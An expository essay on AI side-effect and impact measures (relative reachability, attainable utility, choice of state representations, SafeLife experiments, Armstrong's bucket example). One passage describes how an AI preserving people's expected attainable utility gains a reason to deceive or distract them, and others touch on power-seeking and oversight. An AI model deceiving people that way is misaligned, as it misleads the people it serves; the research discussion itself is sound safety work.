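In the interview on AXRP, Krakovna granted that someone could call the Box result an artifact of a toy environment, but she thought it pointed to something important, because irreversibility comes in degrees. A box loses some freedom of movement against a wall and all of it in a corner.

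Her point still holds with coarser states. An empty room of four squares by four has 16 states if the state is the position of the box. From a square in the middle, the agent can push the box to all 16. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, so 4 states remain reachable and relative reachability gives a penalty of 12/16, or 0.75. In a corner, only one state remains reachable and the penalty is 15/16, or about 0.94. With the middle square as the baseline, the return-based penalty is 1 in both cases. A coarser description therefore makes the return-based measure work in Box, but the measure still gives a bad outcome and a worse one the same penalty.

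### Shorter lists, weights and degrees of similarity

Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability of every state from every other. Krakovna noted in 2018 that realistic environments have too many states for this, and that an agent doesn't know of all of them when it begins to learn. She and her colleagues proposed averaging over a set of representative states instead. An agent might find such a set by learning several policies that each lead somewhere different.

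In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate how reachable one state is from another, using goals drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited. When the agent met a state outside the store, that state had a 1 per cent chance of replacing one inside it. In Box, the agent with the network trapped the box in 22 per cent of episodes. An agent with no penalty did so every time, and an agent that computed the values exactly never did. In a harder puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, while the network reduced the average number of side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

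A store of states sampled from those the agent has visited may not match what people want to preserve. An agent that spends most of its time in the kitchen will store mostly kitchen states. Relative reachability depends on how many states describe each part of the world, so even with a shorter list, the result depends on which states the sampling rule selects.

State weights, the other remedy in the original paper, would let a designer correct for this by giving more weight to what people value. By 2021, Krakovna was less sure that weights were necessary. She said on AXRP that a representation built from features that matter to people might be enough, though she didn't know whether it would be in practice.

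Krakovna and colleagues also worked out a version for large state spaces that gives partial credit for getting close. It uses a distance $\delta$ between states, and in the undiscounted case it defines

$$R_{\delta}(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_t^{\pi},\,y)}\right],$$

where $x_t^{\pi}$ is the state of the world after the agent has started in $x$ and followed the policy $\pi$ for $t$ steps. If the distance is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, the formula gives ordinary reachability.

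A partition is another special case. If the distance is 0 within a class and infinite between classes, reaching any state in the target's class counts as fully reaching the target, and reaching a state outside it counts for nothing. Distances in between merge states partially. If a designer puts the replacement vase at a distance of 0.7 from the original, an agent that can only supply the replacement gets a reachability of $e^{-0.7}$, or about 0.5. This suits an owner who thinks a replacement makes up for half the loss. It also requires the designer to choose a number for every pair of states, whereas a partition only requires deciding whether the two states belong to the same class.

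### States as tasks that someone may want done

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues justify counting lost states by deriving the count from a reason to care about side effects. People will want other things done in the same environment after the current task. If the agent breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. A broken vase wouldn't matter if nobody would ever use the environment again.

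They therefore give the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown later task. Each possible task $i$ is to reach a goal state $g_i$, and $F(i)$ is the probability that this task comes next. Apart from a factor for whether the current task has ended, the extra reward in state $s$ is

$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, R(s; g_i).$$

If the only possible later task is to restore the starting state, the sum has one term, which rewards the agent for keeping that state reachable. This is the return-based definition used as a reward. An overseer who uses it implicitly assumes that people will never want anything except a return to the starting state.

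A second step prevents the agent from hoarding options, as it would if it took food away from someone about to eat it. This step adds an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task and then pursues the same later goal. The real agent collects its reward only when both agents have reached the goal. Suppose the reference agent needs 5 steps. If the real agent needs 3, it has to wait for the reference agent, so the goal is worth $0.99^5$, or 0.951. If it needs 8 because of something it did earlier, the goal is worth $0.99^8$, or 0.923. The loss of 0.028 is exactly the term that relative reachability assigns to that state. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the two methods create the same incentives.

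In Box and in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the exact version of this method caused no side effects, while an agent rewarded only for reversibility trapped every box. The researchers chose the largest $\beta$ at which the agent still earned the full reward for its task, which, unlike the earlier tuning, doesn't require a hidden score for safe behaviour.

The paper sets $F(i) = 1/|S|$, which makes every state equally likely to be the next goal. This is a strong assumption about what people want. In the three-state example, with "intact", "broken" and "replaced", it implies that one request in three will be for a broken vase. If the list has eight directions for the handle of the intact vase, eight requests in ten will be for the grandmother's vase. If it has eight colours of replacement instead, only one request in ten will be for the grandmother's vase. The penalties of 0.33, 0.8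 and 0.1 in the previous section are the probabilities, under this assumption, that the agent can no longer do what someone asks.

Even with this derivation, the result still depends on how finely the list describes each object. But the derivation gives people a way to argue about the list, because they can correct a forecast of requests if it is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the distribution from human feedback, but leave this to future work.

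The researchers also assume that each task has one state as its goal, and they expect simple goals to cover complicated ones. For instance, an agent that has broken neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both. This works for tasks that combine requirements, but many states would satisfy a request for any vase that holds water. If the agent breaks the original vase and a replacement is available, it can still meet that request, yet the sum includes a loss for every state in which the original was whole. To avoid this, a designer has to merge the states that would satisfy the same request.

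### As coarse as possible, but no coarser than human reward allows

Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that the state representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function. A representation with only one state would be too coarse for someone who prefers green vases to red ones, because it couldn't distinguish the colours. The representation can ignore the exact positions of the molecules in the vase, because the person's reward doesn't depend on them.

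A representation is reward-compatible if it never merges two situations that have different values under the true human reward, and the rule is to use the coarsest such representation. The results are sensible for both owners of the broken vase. The owner who only wants something to hold flowers values the original and the replacement equally, so the representation merges them and the breakage is reversible. The breakage is irreversible for the owner whose grandmother made the vase, because that owner values the two differently and the representation keeps them separate.

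The rule can be read in two ways. If an owner would be exactly as happy with a broken vase and a clean kitchen as with a whole vase and a dirty kitchen, the reward is the same, so the coarsest reward-compatible representation merges the two situations. An agent that breaks the vase and then cleans the kitchen therefore counts as having returned to the baseline state, and its penalty is 0. Irreversibility would then mean a loss of value that nothing else can make up for, which isn't what most people mean by the word. Krakovna's example of the colours suggests a different reading, on which the representation keeps every feature that affects the reward. The description would then include the condition of both the vase and the kitchen, and the agent couldn't make up for breaking the vase by cleaning the kitchen.

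Either reading can also discard information that the agent needs for planning. A person may care about a key only because it opens a door. The test of whether a state has been reached can then ignore the key, but the agent's model of the world has to include it.

Krakovna hoped that an agent trained on tasks from people would learn suitable features by itself, but she said in the interview that she hadn't tried to implement this. The gridworld results don't test the rule either, since those agents used the complete list of states that the program supplied.

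The rule also seems to remove the advantage reachability was supposed to have. In the original paper, Krakovna and colleagues faulted other methods for relying on features of the state. A rule that refers to the human reward function requires even more information, because a designer who knew that function could give it to the agent and wouldn't need a penalty.

Krakovna accepted much of this on AXRP. She thought a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and she didn't think independence was very important. Human preferences can enter through the representation, the weights or both. Her position then requires only that these preferences are easier to obtain than the whole of human values, and she said she was not very certain that they are. She also thought a separate term for low impact could make the agent's reward function easier for people to interpret.

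There is some reason to think that a partition is easier to specify than values, because it records only which differences matter, and not which side is better or by how much. Someone who prefers green vases and someone who prefers red ones can use the same states. The owner of the grandmother's vase has to tell the agent that no replacement counts as the original, but doesn't have to say how much the vase is worth to her. The return-based measure requires only this partition and a value for $\beta$. Relative reachability also requires a weight for each state, and such weights are much closer to a full reward function. The argument that states are easier to specify than values is therefore strongest for the return-based measure, which Krakovna and her colleagues rejected.

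## The view that options should be measured over goals, not states

Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility with two colleagues, thinks that designers who search for the right list of states are asking the wrong question. In his view, an event is a big deal if it changes how well someone can get what they want. Attainable utility therefore measures the rewards an agent could still collect instead of the states it could still reach. If this works, designers don't have to decide whether the grandmother's vase and its replacement are the same state.

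### What relative reachability needs outside a gridworld

In an online discussion with Krakovna and others, Turner listed what a robot would need to use relative reachability in the real world. The robot receives only observations, so it needs a fixed ontology and a rule for turning a history of observations into probabilities over possible states of the world. It needs a model of which states it could reach from each possible state, and probabilities for the states inaction would have led to. It also needs a distance that measures how much each discrepancy between two states matters, and weights that record which states people care about. Then it has to calculate the losses over all these states or a representative sample. Turner also asked what would happen if the robot's ontology changed, since the designer would have written the distance and the weights in terms of the old one.

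He claimed that most of these needs disappear if impact is defined as a change in the agent's ability to obtain reward that depends on its observations. For example, a reward function might count the blue pixels in the camera image at each time step. To work out how much of this reward it could obtain, the agent needs only a model that predicts later observations from earlier ones and its own actions. The calculation doesn't compare states of the world, so it doesn't require a measure of distance between them.

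The penalty still depends on the state of the world, because an agent locked in a cupboard can collect fewer blue pixels. Turner compares this to a calculator. The state of the solar system determines what it displays, even though the calculation isn't about the solar system.

However, a camera does merge situations. Suppose the grandmother's vase and its replacement produce the same images whatever the agent does next. Every reward function over images then gives the two vases the same value, so an agent that breaks and replaces the vase loses only the reward it misses during the errand. Although the owner didn't have to choose a partition, using the camera's images has the same effect as a designer merging the two vases, which is the wrong partition for her.

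### The rotated shell and the painted wall

Turner argued that the measures differ in more than their inputs by comparing two actions. A person could rotate by 180 degrees a huge shell of the observable universe that nobody will ever be able to reach, or they could ruin the planet, sparing only what they need to survive. Turner holds that relative reachability gives the rotation the greatest possible impact, while under attainable utility, ruining the planet has the larger impact.

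To see why, consider a small version with no discounting, in which the planet has 95 intact configurations and 5 ruined ones, and the person can bring about any of them from the baseline. The shell has two orientations, so there are 200 states. After the rotation, the person can still bring about all 100 configurations, but only with the shell turned. All 100 states that were reachable from the baseline are lost, so the penalty is 100/200, or 0.5, the highest possible from this baseline. Ruining the planet leaves the 5 ruined configurations reachable with the shell in its original orientation, so the penalty is 95/200, or 0.475.

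Measuring options over the person's own goals reverses the order. Ruining the planet rules out nearly all of those goals, while the rotation rules out none, because none of them depends on the shell.

In the other example, a person in a room can paint part of the wall yellow, but only now, and knows no way to remove the paint before discounting makes a return to the plain wall worthless. The person can also wreck everything around them, now or at any later time. Painting puts every state with a plain wall out of reach, including the wrecked ones, while wrecking leaves the wrecked states with a plain wall within reach. Relative reachability therefore penalizes painting more than wrecking. Attainable utility penalizes wrecking more, because few of an ordinary person's goals depend on a patch of wall.

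A designer could correct both verdicts by choosing coarser states. If the list leaves out the shell, it has 100 states, and the penalty is 0 for the rotation and 0.95 for the ruin of the planet. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar reply. He agreed that attainable utility would penalize the painted wall much less, because reward functions tend to depend on particular aspects of a state. If no reward function in the set depends on how far the agent has moved in some direction, moving that way has no penalty. But he thought relative reachability could get the same benefit if designers described states by their features.

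Shah's reply about the two methods is persuasive. Achieving a goal that rewards the agent once for having any vase on the table is the same as reaching the class of states with a vase on the table, so choosing goals of this type amounts to choosing classes. The reply doesn't address Turner's complaint that somebody has to choose the features. In both examples, the shell and the paint hardly matter because of the person's ordinary values. An agent doesn't start with those values, so a designer who wants the same judgments has to put them into the features or the goals.

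### A theory about people and a method for agents

Shah also distinguished two meanings of "attainable utility". One is a theory that explains why people find events impactful in terms of what they really want. The other is a method for agents, which uses a set of substitute reward functions because the designer doesn't know what people really want.

Turner defended the theory in a 2019 post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He had earlier thought that impact was closely related to change in the identities of objects, but he listed cases that this idea gets wrong, such as losing your keys, being locked in a room or losing your sight. He also asked readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, and predicted that it would feel as impactful as usual. In his experience, an ontological crisis does disturb the feeling of impact. In such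 a crisis, someone learns that the world consists of particles and no longer knows whether anything has value. Turner argued that the crisis would not affect the feeling if the feeling followed a fixed description of the world.

This evidence comes from introspection, and Turner described the theory as an account of people, leaving the question of what to build for later. Even if the theory is right, a designer needs a reason to expect substitute goals to give similar results. Turner's reason is that certain abilities help with almost any goal. An agent loses the ability to pursue any goal if someone switches it off, and gains the ability to pursue nearly any goal if it takes over the world. A large change in power should therefore show up whichever reward functions the designer picks.

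The example of the shell allows a test of this. Replace the person's goals with random ones, each of which assigns every state an independent value between 0 and 1, and let the agent collect the value of the best state it can bring about. With $k$ states to choose from, the best value averages $k/(k+1)$. Ruining the planet reduces the choice from 100 states to 5, so the average loss is $100/101 - 5/6$, or about 0.157. Rotating the shell replaces 100 values with 100 fresh ones. The best of each hundred is close to 1, and the average difference between them is

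$$\frac{2k}{(k+1)(2k+1)},$$

which is about 0.010 for $k = 100$. Random goals thus give the order that Turner wants, even though the list of states still records the shell.

That is an advantage over relative reachability, but it depends on how the designer describes the ruins. Suppose the list distinguishes 200 arrangements of rubble for each ruined configuration. The list then has 1,095 configurations, and 1,000 of them can still be reached after the planet is ruined. The best of 1,000 random values is almost as good as the best of 1,095, so the penalty for ruining the planet nearly vanishes.

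| States in the list | Relative reachability: shell rotated | Relative reachability: planet ruined | Random goals: shell rotated | Random goals: planet ruined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 intact, 5 ruined, shell recorded | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.010 | 0.157 |
| 95 intact, 5 ruined, shell left out | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.157 |
| 95 intact, 1,000 ruined, shell recorded | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

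In the last row, the penalty for rotating the shell is about ten times the penalty for ruining the planet. When goals are drawn at random over a list of states, each arrangement of rubble counts as something that someone might want, so splitting the ruins into more states makes them appear to offer many options.

Turner's preferred goals avoid this list. In the example of the wall, he suggested giving each pixel of the agent's observations a random weight and adding up the rewards over time. An agent whose goal penalises yellow can look at another part of the room, so the paint hardly affects how much reward it can collect, which is a sensible result. But an agent whose goal favours the colours of the grandmother's vase can also look elsewhere, so breaking the vase may hardly affect its reward either. Turner's main concern was to stop agents from catastrophically disempowering people. An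 overseer who also wants to be told about damage to heirlooms would need goals that depend on them.

### Goals need an ontology too

Turner acknowledged a limit of this kind in his notes to the 2019 post. He wrote that a person's ontology can't treat everything as a single state, but that any ontology will do if it can represent what the person cares about. This is close to the condition that defines a reward-compatible representation. It is a weaker requirement than a full list of states with distances and weights, because extra detail in an ontology makes no difference if the goals ignore it. But an agent whose model contains only objects' shapes, weights and positions can't have a goal about heirlooms.

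John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, went further in a reply to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He pointed out that an agent that maximizes utility maximizes the expected value of a function of variables in its own model, and those variables need not correspond to anything in the world. For instance, some people believe in ghosts and may want them to be happy. An AI system that tries to preserve these people's attainable utility could preserve either of two things.

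If the agent preserves the utility people expect, it has a reason to deceive them, since keeping them convinced that they can make ghosts happy works equally well. If it tries to preserve the utility itself, it needs to know which actions affect the happiness of ghosts, and there may be no answer. The same difficulty would arise with an heirloom vase if the owner's grandmother had actually bought it the week before she gave it away.

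Turner accepted the point and added a case in which a person is about to drive off a cliff and would realize this after a moment's thought. The realization would lower the person's estimate of what they can still attain, so a system that protects the estimate has a reason to distract them. He said the formal versions of the theory weren't good enough to serve as an agent's explicit objective. The method was meant to avoid this problem by penalizing changes in the agent's own power, so that the agent doesn't obstruct people even though it has no accurate account of what they want.

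### The SafeLife experiments

The first tests of the method used small gridworlds and random goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints that work. It describes each state by a list of numbers, one for each reward function, and each number is the most reward the agent could obtain starting from that state. The agents avoided side effects without being told what counted as one, even when the designers drew the reward functions uniformly at random.

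*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moves to a much larger setting, SafeLife, which has billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell comes to life, survives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. No cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disturb a changing pattern just by walking up to it.

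The agent earned reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas in three of the four tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. Green cells did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the side-effect score, which the agent never saw.

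The penalty used Q-values, which, as Filan explained on AXRP in an episode with Turner, measure how well you can achieve a goal if you take a given action in a given state. At each step, the penalty was proportional to the absolute difference between the Q-value of the chosen action and that of doing nothing. Both Q-values were for a substitute goal called the auxiliary reward. To create this reward, the researchers had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used the resulting images to train an encoder, a neural network that compressed each image to a single number, which served as the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty.

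Each task had four sets of eight randomly generated levels, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels the agents had trained on. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintain grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
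| Maintain grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Maintain grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks without random yellow cells, this penalty limited side effects about as well as their own method or better, but the agent usually earned less reward. In the fourth task, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. These results are evidence against penalizing raw change in the state, but they don't show whether measuring options over goals works better than reachability, because the researchers didn't test any version of relative reachability.

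One auxiliary reward worked well, but four or eight gave surprisingly poor results, although a small gridworld had required about five. The researchers suspected that destroying patterns makes an agent less able to achieve a wide range of goals, so one goal can stand in for many. They also suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn its task for reasons unrelated to side effects. Multiplying the penalty by a larger constant made the agent more cautious, and beyond a certain point it stopped moving.

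The encoder learned from shrunken grayscale images of the game screen, while all other learning used the game's internal record of its cells. The penalty can therefore protect green cells even when its goal comes from a different description of the game than the rest of the learning uses, and nobody has told the agent that green cells matter. This supports Turner's claim that designers do not need to list valued features by hand.

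The experiment is weaker evidence that the choice of representation doesn't matter. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a random weighting of the pixels, the penalty no longer reduced side effects in the task with red cells, and it did worse than the encoder in two other tasks. In the fourth task, which had random yellow cells, it cut side effects by 48 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the encoder. So the method of turning an image into a goal had a large effect. The experiment also had no counterpart to the grandmother's vase, because an agent that destroyed a green pattern and rebuilt it exactly in time would have had a perfect score.

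### Reversible actions and the states behind them

Turner and colleagues proved a result that connects attainable utility to reversibility. Suppose an agent can certainly get from one state to another in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the most it can attain from the two states differs by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent in the worse state can travel to the better one and continue from there, at worst earning nothing on the way. With $\gamma = 0.97$, as in their experiments, and five steps each way, the two states' values differ by at most 4.7, while the largest possible difference is about 33. Easily reversible actions therefore have small penalties, whichever goals the designer has picked.

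The proof requires a return to exactly the same state. If the states include a clock, no action meets this condition and the theorem gives no useful limit. But if none of the reward functions depends on the clock, and the clock doesn't affect what the agent can do, the designer can drop it from the states and apply the theorem to what remains. In this case the goals determine which differences count, as Turner hoped, but only because someone has already chosen goals that don't depend on the time.

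### What later versions put in place of the goals

Turner later concluded that impact measures aren't very useful for aligning AI systems. Krakovna agreed and said she had also moved on, though she thought the measures had helped clear up confusion. Other researchers have kept parts of the method but changed where its goals come from.

*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the penalty measures the agent's own ability to pursue goals, and looks at effects on other agents instead. Turner himself gave an example of how the two can differ. Connecting to the internet greatly increases what an agent can do, so the penalty is large, although the people around the agent may not find this important.

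*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility to agents that observe only part of the world, as part of a proof that an agent will accept correction. It uses a simulator that takes the current hidden state, the agent's action and the person's reply, and returns the next hidden state. The simulator therefore needs a set of world states, a requirement that Turner wanted to remove by defining rewards over observations.

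Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the learned values of goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The designer then no longer has to choose auxiliary goals, but the penalty can reflect the loss of the grandmother's vase only if at least one overseer scores the vase differently from a replacement.

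## The view that choosing the states takes knowledge of human values

Reachability protects the grandmother's vase only if the list of states distinguishes it from a replacement, and attainable utility protects it only if at least one goal does. Several researchers think every measure of this kind depends on such distinctions, and that nobody can choose suitable states or goals without knowing something about what people value. In their view, the formula still relies on the overseer's judgement, because the overseer has to use it to choose the states or goals.

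### A bucket of water

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues for this view with a thought experiment. A robot has to wade through a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in its way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

In Armstrong's first case, the bucket holds ordinary water and people care only about the rough quantity, which the robot can restore by dipping the bucket in the pool. In the second, the water was balanced for an industrial purpose, so people care about the exact balance of salts, and restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. In the third, the water is from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died, so people care about the exact molecules, and nothing will restore them.

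If the bucket, the pool and the robot are physically the same in all three cases, a measure that depends only on them gives the same penalty each time, and that penalty is wrong in at least one case. A measure that also depended on the widow's attachment to the water could distinguish the cases, but it would be using information about human values.

The robot also cannot solve the problem by leaving every bucket alone. Almost any action destroys something that some possible utility function values, so an agent that avoided all such losses would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that a measure has to distinguish cases where kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required, and that it can do so only by using human preferences.

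Donald Hobson, replying to Armstrong, tried to derive these verdicts from physics. Some descriptions of the world help predict what will happen next, such as the average speed of the grains in a shaken box of sand. Others hardly help, such as a scrambled code computed from the position of one atom, which becomes useless almost immediately. Hobson proposed comparing the world after an action and its reversal with the world after inaction, using only the useful descriptions. The robot's action makes a large difference to many of these descriptions if someone is about to pour the bucket into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are wrong, but almost no difference if someone is about to pour it into the pool anyway.

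This works for the industrial bucket, because the damage spreads. Losing the bath water has no such consequences, apart from the widow's grief. Armstrong answered that people's judgments of what is similar enough don't match physical similarity. For example, someone who needs any liquid at all will accept purple-tinted alcohol, but the widow won't accept fresh water.

Another commenter, Michael Cohen, thought attainable utility might do better than Armstrong expected. If a mixture of salts is expensive to make again, losing it sets back every goal that needs it by roughly that cost. The penalty would then follow the replacement cost without needing any information about human preferences. Replacement cost is a sensible guide for industrial supplies, but a bathful of water costs almost nothing to replace, so the penalty for losing the husband's bathwater would be small.

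Turner answered that the robot would usually walk around the bucket. His main concern was still disempowerment, and he later distinguished it from ordinary side effects in an exchange with Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher. Holtman asked how a measure without human concepts could choose between running over some number of pigeons and some number of cats. Turner thought preventing catastrophic power-seeking wouldn't require human concepts if the problem has a clean solution, but he agreed that fully solving the problem of ordinary side effects would. He also pointed out that an agent's own options hardly depend on a vase on the other side of the planet.

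### Partitions made from billions of variables

In an older proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) explore the use of arbitrary states. They sort possible worlds by the values of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as equivalent if all these variables have the same values in both. The designer needs millions or billions of variables, but doesn't have to think that any one of them matters.

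Let $X$ be the event that someone successfully turns the AI on, and $V_w$ the list of values in world $w$. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|,$$

the largest change that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any class of worlds. The variables don't need careful definitions. The stock exchange's numbers could be whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even though that wire might carry noise in a world without a stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would disturb so many of the variables that errors in a few of them wouldn't matter.

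This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the states must match human concepts exactly, but it addresses only large effects. None of the listed variables changes when a robot kicks a bucket. If the designer adds the salt content of every bucket, the penalty also applies when the bucket holds plain water. Armstrong and Levinstein say they want no *important* impact, and another version of their penalty uses a large set of utility functions that should include everything people may care about.

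The number of variables also affects the penalty, regardless of their importance. Suppose a single variable records whether the stock exchange rises or falls, with even odds, and the AI makes it certain to rise. The penalty is 0.5. Now add 19 unrelated variables, each also with two equally likely values. There are now about a million classes, each with a probability of about one in a million, and making the exchange certain to rise changes each probability by about that amount. The penalty falls to about 0.000001, although the AI has done the same thing. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula. One of them, half the sum of the absolute changes, avoids this problem because it gives 0.5 in both cases.

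The designer also has to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption. That takes knowledge of the machine but not of anyone's values. The proposal therefore supports a limited form of this section's view, that how much the designer needs to know about human values depends on the harm. A designer might detect the ruin of the planet with almost any broad set of variables, but has to know about the widow to protect the bath water.

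### What goes wrong without human distinctions

In a 2019 online discussion about whether impact measures were worth pursuing, Krakovna listed three concerns about using them in the real world.

Krakovna was most concerned about irrelevant factors. Heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules change constantly, and a measure that weights them the same as everything else will mostly measure them. Drawing goals at random doesn't help, because most of them would reward particular arrangements of air. An agent that can't perceive air molecules avoids the problem, since all those arrangements look the same to it. But people would want an agent to notice a poisonous gas, even one they can't see themselves. She thought it would be difficult to filter out irrelevant factors automatically, and that a useful measure might therefore have to depend on human values.

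Coarse features that a designer chooses for convenience can fail in the same way. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If two reactions have equal output, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases two tonnes of oxygen, the controller picks the poison. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the controller will shut the plant down rather than switch to the reaction that releases oxygen. Someone has to include toxicity in the description of the state, and people care about toxicity because they care about living things.

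Krakovna also worried about butterfly effects, in which small causes have large, unpredictable results. Taking a different route to work may change who meets whom and which children are born. Coarser states don't remove this problem, because any reasonable description of the world includes who exists. People deal with it by taking responsibility only for effects they could easily have predicted. If a measure used this rule, an agent that predicts better than people might have a reason to pursue its goals through effects the measure doesn't count. Filan similarly said on AXRP that a butterfly that alters next year's weather shouldn't count as causing a side effect, but an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city should.

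Armstrong and Levinstein's partial answer is to compare probabilities instead of outcomes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and then votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. Nobody could have predicted this, so the breakfast hardly changed either candidate's chances and the penalty is small. An agent that could predict the effect of the apricots would change those chances and receive a larger penalty. Lindner and colleagues recommended the idea in 2021 but knew of no working implementation.

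The last concern was that in a chaotic world every action is irreversible, including doing nothing, because each leads to a future with different states. The agent can then never reach the baseline, just as it can't when the states include a clock. Krakovna thought an agent could still preserve options, because a goal that rewards the presence of vases is harder to achieve after the vase breaks, however else the futures differ. She expected chaos to cause no further trouble for someone who had a good set of goals, so answering this concern depends on solving the problem of irrelevant factors.

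Filan drew a stronger conclusion in the same discussion. Switching on any computer that does important work changes air currents, the weather, and when people do things. He found it hard to see how a measure could work without a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is. He suspected that producing one would take about as much human input as learning values, in which case a designer could learn the values and drop the measure. He called this more an impression than a belief.

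A participant called Vaniver agreed that relative reachability had shown how value-laden an ontology has to be, but found this useful. Designers usually ask people which of two situations is better and train a utility function on the answers. They could instead ask how the situations differ, or by how much, and train an ontology on those answers. Vaniver wasn't sure this would make the main problem easier, but it is a different way of telling an agent about human values.

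Shah objected that independence from human values, safety from catastrophe, and usefulness are hard to combine. The two extreme partitions require no knowledge of values, but treating every arrangement of atoms as a separate state makes the agent useless, and treating all arrangements as one state permits any catastrophe. A partition between these extremes can be both safe and useful, but the arguments so far suggest that choosing one requires knowledge of human values. Shah presented this difficulty as an expectation and did not prove that the three aims conflict in every possible measure.

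### Which measures survive a change of states

Turner had claimed that attainable utility doesn't depend on how a designer represents the world. In 2019, after discussing this with Shah, Krakovna worked out a sense in which the claim could be true.

She considered only reward-compatible representations, which never merge situations with different values under the true human reward. A measure is invariant if it gives the same results for all reward-compatible representations. If the definition covered every representation, it would include the one with a single state. The measure is always 0 in that representation, so an invariant measure would have to be 0 everywhere.

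In her example, a person wants a vase in the room and doesn't care whether it is green or blue. The coarsest reward-compatible representation has two states, "vase" and "no vase". A finer one has "green vase", "blue vase" and "no vase". Suppose the room has a green vase, the agent breaks it, and the only replacements are blue. Before breaking the vase, the agent could have brought about any of the three states in the finer representation. The table gives the penalty without discounting, with inaction as the baseline. For attainable utility, the agent collects the value of the best state it can bring about.

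| Measure | Two states | Three states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return-based | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability of single states | 0 | 0.33 |
| Relative reachability of the sets "any vase" and "no vase" | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, one goal: any vase | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, random values for each state | 0 | 0.083 |

Both measures that use single states change when the designer separates green from blue. Attainable utility with random goals also changes, because some of those goals give green vases the highest value. The best of three random values between 0 and 1 averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so losing the green vase lowers the average by 1/12. The rows that stay at 0 use targets that ignore colour, and the designer can still define those targets in the finer representation by grouping green with blue.

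Krakovna concluded that attainable utility and the reachability of sets are both invariant if and only if the designer defines them over the coarsest reward-compatible representation. The "if" part has a short proof. In that representation, two situations share a state exactly when their rewards are equal. Any other reward-compatible representation can split these states but can't merge parts of different ones, so each original state is still available as a set of smaller states. The number of steps the agent needs to reach a set depends on the physical situations in it, not on how the designer divides them. But the agent must still plan with the full details, such as whether it has the key to a locked door.

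For the "only if" part, Krakovna gave the example of random goals over a finer representation. This shows that some measures defined over finer states change, but not that all do. The claim follows if every target must be a set of states in every reward-compatible representation. The coarsest representation is reward-compatible, so a target such as "green vase" is ruled out because it is not a set of that representation's states. But Krakovna's definition requires only equal results, and measures can agree by coincidence. For instance, if the shop also sells green vases, all five measures in the table give 0 for both representations.

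Turner's goals are defined over camera images, so changing the list of states doesn't change them. But some of them reward green pixels, and the agent may get a penalty for losing a colour that nobody cares about. A measure that doesn't depend on the list of states may therefore still fail to track what people value.

If another owner does care about colour, the two-state representation isn't reward-compatible, so the penalty of 0 is a mistake, even though the formula, the vases and the shop haven't changed. Krakovna used this point to defend Armstrong's bucket example. A measure with no information about human values can't guarantee that its representation is reward-compatible, so invariance across reward-compatible representations doesn't let it distinguish between the buckets. On AXRP she said she wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but she accepted what it was meant to show.

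### How much of human values a partition contains

A partition that groups situations of equal value contains less information than a reward function. If it has $k$ classes, there are

$$k! = k \times (k-1) \times \dots \times 1$$

ways to rank them from best to worst without ties. With the three classes "original vase", "replacement" and "no vase", there are 6 rankings, including that of an owner who always hated the original. With ten classes there are 3,628,800.

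Armstrong makes a similar point in his exchange with Krakovna. He thinks defining low impact requires knowing some human preferences but not all, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small change. Krakovna agreed with him.

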